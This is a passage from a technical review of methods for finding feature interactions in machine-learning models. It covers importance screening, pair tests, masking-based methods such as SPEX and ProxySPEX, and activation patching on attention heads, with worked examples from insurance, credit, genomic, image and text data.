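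Later researchers have used stronger checks. They test whether an interaction recurs in a second model trained on different rows of data, whether adding it to an additive model improves predictions, or whether specialists already knew about it. These checks are better at finding false interactions than missed ones, because researchers mostly apply them to pairs that a method has already reported.

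### The full procedure on virus genomes and medical records

Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, come closest to running the whole two-stage screen on real data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Arrange the features in a hierarchy, with single features at the bottom and larger and larger groups above them.
2. Shuffle or erase each feature or group and compare the model's error with its error on the intact data, row by row. A signed-rank test, which checks whether positive and negative differences balance out, shows whether the error usually rises.
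3. Work down the hierarchy, testing the members of a group only if the group itself passed. A correction at each level limits the share of false discoveries.
4. Pair the features and groups that passed. For each pair, test whether the changes in the model's output from perturbing the two separately add up to the change from perturbing both.

The cutoff is a significance level rather than a rank, which avoids masking. Shuffling features in groups helps when some are near-copies of each other. The fourth step uses the model's output before any conversion to a probability, because that conversion can make additive effects look like interactions.

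Lee and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with 500 binary features, of which 50 mattered and formed 50 interacting pairs. They used the true formula with random noise added instead of a trained model. On average, at most 5% of the reported pairs were false. The table shows how many real pairs they found and roughly how often both features in a pair would pass the first stage if features passed independently.

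| Test rows | Important features and groups found | Both members pass (calculated) | Real pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 52% | 13% |
| 128 | 85% | 72% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| 16,384 | 98% | 95% | 95% |

With few rows, the pair test missed many interactions that had probably passed the screen, but with many rows, nearly all the missed interactions were ones the screen had removed. Even so, these were easy conditions for a screen, because every interacting feature also had a main effect.

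The first real dataset came from 65 strains of herpes simplex virus, bred by mixing two parent strains. Each of the 547 features recorded which parent one stretch of a strain's genome came from. Three random forests predicted the severity of three eye diseases in infected mice, with a cross-validated R² of 0.45 to 0.56. After 500 shuffles of every feature and group, the first stage left 40, 36 and 24 features or groups for the three diseases. These formed 780, 630 and 276 pairs, whereas testing every pair of single features would have required 149,331 tests per disease.

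Only one of these pairs passed the second stage. It consisted of two stretches of the genome in the forest for stromal keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea. One of the two had the largest effect of any feature or group paired for that disease. Lee and colleagues also paired larger groups from the middle of the hierarchy and found three significant interactions among 435 candidate pairs for the same disease.

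These results are weak evidence that the forests contained few interactions. The sample was small, and in the simulation, 64 test rows were enough to find only 37% of the real pairs. The pair test can also miss interactions when features are shuffled. For the term 2x₄x₅ in the five-feature example, the separate changes, averaged over many shuffles, add up to −4x₄x₅, while the joint change is −2x₄x₅. The gap is −2 in half the rows and +2 in the other half, so the differences balance and a signed-rank test detects no interaction, however large the coefficient. Correlation or uneven inheritance can upset this balance, which may be why some pairs were still detectable. The simulation could not have revealed the problem because Lee and colleagues set features to zero there instead of shuffling them, which gives every gap the same sign. The joint permutation contrast avoids the problem by averaging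 squared errors.

The second dataset contained the medical records of 28,101 asthma patients. Lee and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence of events in order, to predict whether a patient's asthma would flare up within 90 days. Given a random patient who had a flare-up and one who did not, the model ranked the first higher 76% of the time. Of 8,740 diagnoses and groups of diagnoses, 3,179 passed the importance test. Keeping only the most specific ones leaves 2,120, which form about 2.2 million pairs. Lee and colleagues tested none of these pairs, and wrote that they had not yet found an effective way to search the space of interactions while controlling false discoveries. With this much data, even slight effects can be significant, so a significance cutoff does little to shorten the list.

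Neither application shows how many interactions the first stage discarded, because Lee and colleagues tested only pairs that had passed it. Counting them would require screening a model's features by permutation importance and also testing every pair. A brief search found no published analysis of real data that did both.

### French motor insurance

Gao and Sun tested all 36 pairs of the nine rating factors in a set of 678,013 French motor policies. They modelled the logarithm of the claim rate with XGBoost and repeated the analysis on five splits of the data. Their method, LENS, keeps a pair if a second model, trained on separate rows, reproduces enough of the pattern in the first. The table gives averages over the five splits for six of the pairs. Strength is the typical size of the interaction as a share of the spread of the predictions. Bonus-malus is a scale that rises when a driver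 makes claims.

| Pair | Strength | Rank by strength | Pattern reproduced | Splits in which LENS kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age × brand | 24.7% | 1.0 | 90% | 5 |
| Driver age × bonus-malus | 14.1% | 2.2 | 62% | 5 |
| Vehicle age × region | 10.5% | 4.6 | 10% | 0 |
| Bonus-malus × region | 9.3% | 5.4 | 20% | 1 |
| Bonus-malus × brand | 7.7% | 8.6 | 65% | 4 |
| Brand × fuel type | 3.1% | 20.0 | 99% | 5 |

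The first pair, vehicle age and brand, recurs because new cars of a brand coded B12 had 0.45 claims per policy-year in the raw data, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. Both models in the first split had learned this. The first predicted a claim rate for new B12 cars that was 2.3 times what the separate effects of age and brand would give, and the second predicted about twice. For vehicle age and region, each model had learned different regional adjustments for new cars. These adjustments were probably noise, because each model's training data had only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region.

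As a separate check, Gao and Sun added pairs to an additive model and measured its predictions on held-out policies. LENS kept 12 pairs on average, and adding them gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36. The seven strongest pairs, chosen without a replication test, gave only about half. The choice of pairs mattered more with less data. With 20,000 policies per model, XGBoost predicted worse than the additive model, but adding the six or seven pairs that LENS extracted from XGBoost made the additive model predict better than either original model. Adding all 36 pairs helped less.

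The results also agree with earlier actuarial work. Eleven pairs passed in at least four of the five splits, including all eight pairs reported across two earlier studies. Eleven pairs picked at random would include two or three of the eight on average. This is good evidence that the pairs are not artefacts of XGBoost, but the earlier studies analysed the same French data, so it does not show that the interactions hold for other insurers. The agreement would also be incomplete if we counted bonus-malus × region, which one of the two studies recommended at a later step but LENS kept in only one split.

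The same pair also appeared in a neural network built for this kind of data. In *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025) designed a network whose prediction, on the log scale, is a sum of terms that each depend on one or two features. This let them train a term for every pair in a single run, without a screen. To score the pairs, they fixed an additive model, added one pair term at a time, and measured how much the error fell on held-out policies. Bonus-malus × brand ranked first and bonus-malus × region second.

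When Richman and colleagues computed H² on a fitted machine-learning model, the same pairs led but in a different order. They explain that H² describes a model that already contains all its interactions, whereas their score measures what one interaction adds to a model with none. Their own ranking also changed once the model contained an interaction. After they added bonus-malus × brand and scored the remaining pairs again, the best addition was driver age × bonus-malus, not bonus-malus × region. LENS also kept both of the pairs they chose in at least four splits. Taking the top two pairs from the first ranking would have included bonus-malus × region, which usually failed to replicate.

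In Gao and Sun's test, adding all 36 pairs closed only about half the gap between the additive model and XGBoost. Much of the remaining gap is more likely due to Gao and Sun adding each pair as a fixed table of adjustments, without refitting its shape, than to interactions among three or more features, which a search for pairs would miss. Richman and colleagues' network cannot contain those larger interactions, yet it predicted better than an ordinary neural network and two transformer-based ones.

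### What an importance cutoff would lose

Gao and Sun do not report permutation importances, but their list still limits how well a screen could do. The eleven pairs that passed in at least four splits involve seven of the nine rating factors. To retain all eleven pairs, a screen would have to keep all seven factors, which leaves 21 of the 36 possible pairs to test.

A cutoff of five would reduce the tests to ten, but would lose at least three of the eleven pairs, whichever features ranked highest. In the best case, the top five would be vehicle age, brand, vehicle power, driver age and bonus-malus, and the screen would lose the two pairs with fuel type and the one between driver age and region. Their strengths are 3%, 6% and 11% of the spread of the predictions, so not all of these losses would be trivial. If the top five included one of the two factors that appear in none of the eleven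 pairs, the screen would keep at most five pairs.

The French data show that keeping only a short list of features can lose interactions that replicate, even under the most favourable ranking. A cutoff on the strength of the pairs would also lose some. For example, brand × fuel type ranked only 20th on average, but the second model reproduced 99% of its pattern. A table with 36 pairs doesn't need screening, however, and a wider table might have its interactions concentrated in a smaller share of its features.

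### Two credit datasets

Gao and Sun also analysed 10,459 credit applications and the records of 30,000 credit-card holders. Each dataset has 23 features, which form 253 pairs. XGBoost predicted no better than an additive model on either dataset, which suggests that there was little interaction to find.

| | Credit applications | Card holders |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept by LENS (average of five splits) | 2.0 | 5.2 |
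| Log loss, additive model | 0.5508 | 0.4312 |
| Log loss with LENS pairs | 0.5508 | 0.4303 |
| Log loss with all 253 pairs | 0.5915 | 0.4421 |
| Log loss, XGBoost | 0.5633 | 0.4325 |

Log loss penalises confident wrong predictions, and lower is better. The LENS pairs made no difference to predictions on the first dataset and improved them slightly on the second. The lists also changed a lot from split to split. Only one pair, a card holder's latest repayment status and latest bill, appeared in all five splits of either dataset. Most of the others may be interactions too weak to detect reliably, or noise that happened to recur.

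Repayment status appeared in eight of the 16 different pairs found in the card-holder data. Even if it ranked first, a screen would also have to keep its eight partners to test all of those pairs. An analyst who expects one feature to dominate could test it with every other feature, which takes only 22 tests here, and screen the remaining features as usual.

Comparing a flexible model with an additive one also takes little compute, which makes it a good first step before searching for interactions. If the flexible model predicts no better, its interactions are unlikely to be much use for prediction, though they could still matter to someone auditing the model.

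### Medical insurance and other tables

The clearest interaction comes from a random forest that Oh trained to predict medical insurance charges for 1,338 people. Smoking had by far the largest effect, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30, the usual threshold for obesity. For smokers at or above 30, smoking added an average of $7,198 more to the prediction than it did when their other features were replaced with other people's values, while for smokers below 30 it added an average of $8,804 less.

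Oh then measured pairs directly. Smoking and body-mass index had an average interaction of $3,464, followed by age and number of children at $899 and age and body-mass index at $788. Analysts of this dataset commonly include the interaction between smoking and obesity, which supports the result. Oh also switched each person's smoking status in the model, and the change in the prediction correlated at 0.96 with the importance the method had given to smoking. This confirms that the method describes the forest correctly, but it is not evidence of how smoking affects medical costs. The sample had only seven smokers at or above the threshold.

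A screen should find this interaction easily, because one of its two features is the most important in the model and the analyst only has to keep body-mass index as well. The case therefore provides little evidence about pure interactions. With only eight features, the analyst could also test all 28 pairs without a screen.

Comparing datasets gives a better idea of when a screen is likely to work. Oh applied the method to six datasets with six kinds of model, including neural networks, and recorded how often a feature's interaction was active in an individual prediction. Interactions were active in 78–90% of cases for California house prices, probably because location features act jointly. They were active in only 7–17% of cases for census data with 81 columns and for Ames, Iowa, house prices with 226 columns. A screen is more useful for these wide tables, where most columns rarely interact.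 Almost every feature interacts in the California data, so any cutoff would risk losing real pairs, but with only eight features there is less need for a screen. These figures are rough because Oh used ten predictions for each combination of model and dataset. However, they were similar across kinds of model, which suggests that they reflect the data and not just one learning algorithm.

Oh's results also show how much a ranking can depend on whether replacement values are drawn from similar rows or from the whole table. In random forests trained on bike rental data, the two approaches agreed on only about half to two-thirds of the three most important features. On the insurance data, they agreed on about nine-tenths. The biggest changes involved strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude. Two analysts screening the same model could therefore test different pairs of features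 if they chose replacement values differently.

An importance score for an individual prediction also does not show whether a feature acts through interactions. Oh compared cases with almost equal SHAP values in forests trained on four datasets and found that 45–57% of them differed in how the feature acted. For example, alcohol content had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines. Its effect in the first was nearly the same with or without the wine's other properties, while in the second those properties strengthened it.

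### A neural network with weak interactions

Some trained networks may contain few strong interactions. Charbonneau, Deck and Schneider (2026), in *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning*, trained a small network (331 weights) to predict daily changes in albedo, the share of sunlight that snow reflects. Its four inputs are current albedo, air temperature, snowfall and the height of the sun. They trained it on about 87,000 daily records from 40 sites and tested it at 700 others, where its median error was 6.8%.

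They did not use permutation importance because the inputs are correlated. With four inputs, they could compute H, the square root of H², for all six pairs.

| Pair | H |
|---|---|
| Sun height × temperature | 0.18 |
| Snowfall × sun height | 0.13 |
| Snowfall × temperature | 0.12 |
| Snowfall × albedo | 0.11 |
| Albedo × sun height | 0.09 |
| Albedo × temperature | 0.04 |

All six values are below 0.2, so less than 4% of each pair's joint variation is non-additive. Charbonneau and colleagues concluded that the network is mostly additive and then interpreted each input separately. The lowest value, for albedo and temperature, is surprising because they had given the network the product of the two as an extra input to make that interaction easy to learn. The network apparently made little use of it.

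Interactions in a "mostly additive" network can still matter by some standards. An H of 0.18 means that the typical departure from additivity is 18% as large as the typical variation in the pair's joint effect. If that joint effect had half the spread of the network's predictions, the interaction would move them by about 9% of their spread, well above the 2% Gao and Sun treat as material. The strongest pair in the French data moved predictions by 25%. H is also an average, so it could miss an interaction confined to rare conditions such as very heavy snowfall, where the network had few training examples.

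## Evidence from neural networks on images and text

The snow network had only six pairs of features to test. A 500-word film review has 124,750 pairs of words, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so a screen could save far more time on text and images. But shuffling a column no longer makes sense, because the tenth word of one review has nothing to do with the tenth word of another, unlike the entries in a column of driver ages, which are all ages.

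### Hiding inputs instead of shuffling them

Researchers instead hide part of the input, such as by replacing a word or sentence with a placeholder or blurring a patch of an image, and measure how the output changes. This is usually called masking, which is unrelated to strong main effects masking an interaction in a ranking. The output measured is typically the score of the predicted class for a classifier. For a model that writes text, it can be the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave to the full prompt. The result usually explains one prediction. The method doesn't use the true outcome, so the result also reflects anything the model learned from noise.

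The result also depends on what else the analyst hides at the same time. If the analyst hides each input with probability one half, independently of the others, the inputs become independent on/off switches and the theory for independent features applies exactly. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists a score called influence, which is the total effect T_j of a switch. An analyst can estimate it by resetting one switch at random, much as shuffling does for a column, and a threshold on it gives the same guarantee as a threshold on permutation importance. As with shuffling correlated features, some of the measured change may come from extrapolation, because a review with half its words missing is unlike the text the model trained on.

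Popular single-input scores often leave out part of an input's total effect. The Banzhaf value is the average change from adding an input to a random selection of the others. According to the formulas Butler and colleagues list, it contains only the main effect, while the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, includes parts of some larger interactions but nothing from pure pairs.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the review "Her acting never fails to impress". In a simplified version, the score is +1 when the input contains both "never" and "fails" or neither, and −1 when it contains only one. Each word then has a total effect of 1 but Banzhaf and Shapley values of zero, so a screen on either value would discard the pair. In the real example, single-input methods gave both words positive scores, as if each were favourable by itself.

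### Weights and mixed differences

Early interaction detectors for neural networks did not rank single inputs first. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, looked for interactions in the network's weights, without running the model on modified inputs. Two features can interact only if their paths meet at some hidden unit, so the method scores a set of features at each first-layer unit. It multiplies an average of the features' absolute weights into the unit by the total strength of the paths from that unit to the output. The average must be one that is zero whenever any of the weights is zero, such as the minimum.

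To avoid scoring every possible set, the method sorts the features at each unit by weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on. If a unit has weights of 3, 2 and 0.5 on x₁, x₂ and x₃, the candidates are x₁ with x₂, and all three together. The pair x₂ and x₃ is not a candidate at that unit, so a feature with large weights at every unit could prevent pairs without it from ever being considered. Main effects can also create spurious interactions, so Tsang and colleagues tried adding a small separate network for each feature to absorb its main effect.

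This method suits networks that take tabular data as input. Image and language models usually apply the same weights at every position in their early layers, so a large weight does not identify a particular pair of pixels or words.

ArchDetect, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, works on any model by hiding inputs. For each pair it computes

output with both − output with only i − output with only j + output with neither,

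which is zero if the two inputs act additively. It does this once with all the other inputs visible and once with all of them hidden, then averages the squares. Because pairs share many of the same model calls, p inputs take p² + p + 2 calls. That is 2,552 calls for 50 words but about 250,000 for 500.

Ranking the words first would greatly reduce the number of calls. Measuring each of 500 words alone in both settings takes 1,002 calls, and testing all pairs among the top thirty takes another 870. However, this screen can miss words that interact. Suppose a classifier recognises a topic whenever it sees at least two of four key words. Hiding one key word from the full text or showing one alone doesn't change the output, so all four would score zero and be screened out. ArchDetect would find all six pairs when the other words are hidden. Hiding each word at random with probability one half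 would also reveal the key words, because each one changes the answer when exactly one of the other three is visible, which happens three times in eight.

ArchDetect can miss interactions that occur only when some other inputs are visible and others are hidden, such as one between two words that requires a third to be present and a fourth to be missing. Its designers assume that such interactions are unlikely. Such interactions also matter less for explaining the original text, in which every word is present.

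### Second derivatives on images

If a model is smooth, a second derivative measures how quickly the effect of one input changes with another. Integrated Hessians adds up these derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. It scores pairs of inputs without first screening them by importance. Many networks use ReLU units, which are linear in pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The method therefore needs a smooth replacement for these units. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as computationally demanding.

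H-Sets comes closer to an importance screen. It uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions. In each region it examines, it starts from the pixel with the highest score on Integrated Gradients, a single-input method that averages first derivatives along a similar path. It then computes second derivatives between that pixel and all the others and adds the strongest partners to a set. If the set is not full, the search continues from the strongest partner. Only the first pixel has to be important by itself, so a pixel with no main effect can still enter the set as its partner.

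Mehrotra and colleagues compared this starting rule with random starting pixels on four image classifiers. They measured how far accuracy fell when they replaced the highlighted pixels, so a higher score means the pixels mattered more to the model. On ImageNet photographs, the scores averaged 0.34 with important starting pixels and 0.27 with random ones. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, they averaged 0.63 and 0.52, respectively.

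This comparison provides little evidence about missed interactions. Starting from important pixels should improve the score even if the method finds no interactions, because the score depends on finding important pixels. On the bird photographs, Integrated Gradients alone averaged 0.60, well above H-Sets with random starts. The score for one ImageNet model also stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 when the threshold for an interaction was changed from 0.1 to 0.8. A proper test of the starting rule would need images or models with known interactions, so that someone could count the sets the rule misses.

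### Finding interactions in long texts

SPEX searches for interactions of any size without scoring each candidate separately. It assumes that only a few interactions matter. Each interaction raises the output for some patterns of hidden words and lowers it for others. Kang and colleagues choose the patterns so that the possible interactions fall into a limited number of groups. When one interaction dominates its group, how its sign changes across further patterns identifies the words involved, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. The algorithm then subtracts that interaction and looks for the next.

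SPEX takes about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs need about 30,000. In one test, GPT-4o mini usually answered a harmless variant of the trolley problem incorrectly. SHAP attributed the errors mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. SHAP had scored the last sentence, the only one containing "pulling", as helping the model.

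ProxySPEX reduces the number of calls by training a simpler model:

1. Hide random subsets of the inputs, keeping each input with a chance of one half, and record the model's output for each subset.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from which inputs are visible.
3. Calculate the interactions in the trees exactly and keep the largest. About 200 terms were enough on the two tasks where Butler and colleagues tested this.
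4. Optionally, re-estimate the sizes of these terms from the recorded outputs.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two question-answering datasets, and images with captions, with roughly 60 to 512 inputs per example. For an example with 100 inputs, they used between about 1,300 and 5,300 model calls. They measured faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts on new random subsets of the inputs. ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls, and was roughly 15–25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear model with one coefficient per input. LASSO stopped improving as the number of calls grew, because it cannot represent interactions however much data it has.

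A linear model can rank both members of a pair highly and still predict their joint effect badly, so better faithfulness does not by itself show that LASSO's highest-ranked inputs would be a bad shortlist. In a second, more relevant experiment, Butler and colleagues used each method to choose inputs to remove. Removing the inputs ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing the ones LASSO chose. Single-input coefficients therefore missed some inputs that mattered in combination.

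### Do larger interactions come with their smaller subsets?

ProxySPEX relies on a pattern close to heredity: if three words interact, some pairs among them and some of the single words should also have effects. To check this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX, which does not assume the pattern, on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. For each of the largest terms, they removed one input at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also among the largest terms. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets were. Nearly all the large interactions could also be built up one input at a time, with every intermediate set among the largest terms.

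That average is weaker support for screening than it seems, because it includes single inputs, which satisfy the condition automatically. Suppose a list of 100 terms contains the overall average, 60 single inputs and 39 pairs, and only one member of each pair is among the 60. The measure would still be 80.5%, and every pair could be built up from one of its members, but a screen that kept only those 60 inputs would lose all 39 pairs. The real lists were probably better than this, since Butler and colleagues report that a stricter measure, which requires every subset to be present, also favoured the pattern.

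Hiding inputs creates some of this pattern by itself. If two words affect the output only when both are visible, each word also has a main effect, as in the earlier example of 4x₁x₂. An interaction like the one in "never fails", where showing one word reverses the effect of the other, need not produce main effects.

The evidence therefore supports starting with inputs that have strong effects and then searching for their partners, as boosted trees and H-Sets do. It gives much weaker support to requiring every member of an interaction to rank near the top. A smaller set counts as present anywhere in the list, so the single words in an important interaction might still rank below many others. The pattern also applies to one review or image at a time, and a word that matters in one review may not appear in the next.

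ProxySPEX can fail when an interaction occurs without effects from smaller subsets of its inputs. Butler and colleagues created functions from ten random interactions of this kind, each with five inputs, and the boosted trees performed poorly. Greedy trees have the same problem with pure interactions in tabular data.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor, ProxySHAP, that can correct some of these errors. It also trains trees on the model's outputs for random subsets of the inputs, but then estimates the interactions in whatever the trees failed to predict. In tests on 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX, and it remained usable with more than 1,000 inputs. The correction needs many model calls when there are many inputs, and with too few calls it can add more noise than it removes. Thies and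 colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. The analyst therefore usually has to rely on the trees alone for long texts, where a screen would save the most time.

### Using internal components as the inputs

The same approach works inside a network. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) treats the study of inputs, training examples and internal components as one problem, in which researchers remove some of them and measure the effect. In a language model, the components are often attention heads, which move information between words. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs.

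Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of this model and recorded its accuracy on history questions. They then used ProxySPEX and LASSO separately to choose which heads to keep. The models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate on new questions than those pruned with LASSO. Interactions accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers.

Ranking heads individually can be enough for finding a few important heads, which is easier than finding every head that interacts with another. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a search for the five heads that matter most for mathematics, a method that doesn't model interactions did about as well with 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of evaluations,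 so this was not its best performance.

### Components that back each other up

When one component can take over from another, removing either may have little effect. Researchers found such backups in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, by studying sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Some heads copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads can do the same job. The researchers who first mapped these heads found the backups only by removing whole groups of heads at once.

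In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how badly single-head rankings misplace these heads. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. Each of their 1,000 prompt pairs contained a normal sentence and a version in which no name was repeated. They measured each head's effect both by replacing its activation in the normal run and by inserting its normal activation into the altered run. These are Oh's effect in context and effect alone, respectively, applied to heads instead of features. The difference between the two effects is the head's interaction with everything else that changed.

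| Heads | Rank by effect alone | Rank by effect in context |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest name-copying head | 1 | 12 |
| Four backup heads that also copy names | 4–12 | 15–128 |
| Nine heads that help detect the repeated name | 19–139 | 2–26 |

A screen based on either ranking can miss useful heads. The usual method measures each head's effect in context, which gives the backup heads low ranks. Measuring each head's effect in isolation gives low ranks to heads that are useful only when later heads can act on their output. With a cutoff of 26, the size of the known circuit, the second ranking would drop eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. Both rankings count harmful effects as negative, so sorting by absolute size would change some of the ranks.

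How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts and the model. Their correlation was 0.996 on a task where the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but 0.51 on the names task with GPT-2 small and 0.15 with GPT-2 medium. When two prompts are very similar, patching changes the network so little that its response is almost additive. An analyst who tests a screen only on such prompts could wrongly conclude that backups are rare.

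Ranking heads by the size of their interaction with the rest of the network, as Oh does with features, would not completely solve the problem. Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the main name-copying heads and measured the others again. One backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction with the rest of the network had been only −0.07. A head can therefore interact strongly with one group of heads and still have a total interaction near zero, because its interactions with other heads offset that one. Three of the four backup heads in the table hardly changed, despite clear interactions with the rest of the network.

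*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that inserting components and removing them can lead to opposite conclusions about whether they matter. Its construction has several redundant components. Inserting any one of them from another run changes the answer, but removing any one moves the output only halfway to the point where the answer would change, so an analyst who tried only removals would conclude that none of them mattered.

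### False negatives from faster patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often use a faster approximation called attribution patching. It calculates how sensitive the output is to every component in one backward pass, then assumes that the output changes linearly with each component's activation. This assumption adds a second way to miss a component whose removal would have a large effect.

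*AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. An attention head can attend so strongly to one word that small changes have no effect, although a large change would. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. *AtP* proposes a correction for each, as well as a check that sets aside the highest-ranked components and patches random subsets of the rest to see whether anything important remains.

The same check could help with an interaction screen. If two discarded components back each other up, a random half of the discarded components will include both about a quarter of the time, and removing that half should have a visible effect. But the check would miss discarded components that back up ones the screen kept, as some of GPT-2's backup heads do. To find those, the analyst would also have to remove some of the highest-ranked components.

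Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of attribution patching's error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change, not from the component itself. They calculate how much the output curves in the direction of the change. If the curvature is large relative to the straight-line estimate, or the estimate is zero, they flag the component and correct its score. On Llama 3.1 8B, a more thorough version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

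This screen already has a second stage, but it improves the scores of individual components instead of testing pairs. Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the effect of patching one component at a time, so a backup component that activation patching misses would still score low. Zhang and Wang leave out the terms for how pairs of components affect each other, because the number of steps needed to calculate them grows with the square of the number of components.

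### Where a screen might still save time

None of these experiments ranks inputs or components by total effect, tests pairs among the highest-ranked, and then counts the interactions this screening missed. Permutation-style screening of large networks is therefore still a proposal, and for text it may be no faster than the alternatives. For a 300-word text, thirty rounds of resetting each word in turn would take about 9,000 model calls before any pairs were tested, while ProxySPEX's smallest setting needs about 4,900 for the whole search.

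The potential time saving is larger for attention heads. Butler and colleagues' evaluations took about 1.7 seconds each. At that speed, thirty rounds on all 523,776 pairs of heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 309 days on one processor. Ranking the 1,024 heads first, then testing only the pairs among the top fifty, would take about 32 hours.

The difficulty is choosing how many other heads to switch off during the ranking. Switching off half of them would probably ruin the model's answers, leaving little to measure. If only 5% were off, the model would keep working, but any given pair of backups would be off together in only one run in 400. Their interaction would then contribute very little to either head's score, as with the two rarely prescribed drugs.

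GPT-2 small would be a good model for measuring which interactions such a screen misses. Its 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair on 1,000 prompts would take about ten million runs. A researcher could then apply each ranking to the same results and count the interacting pairs that fall below its cutoff.
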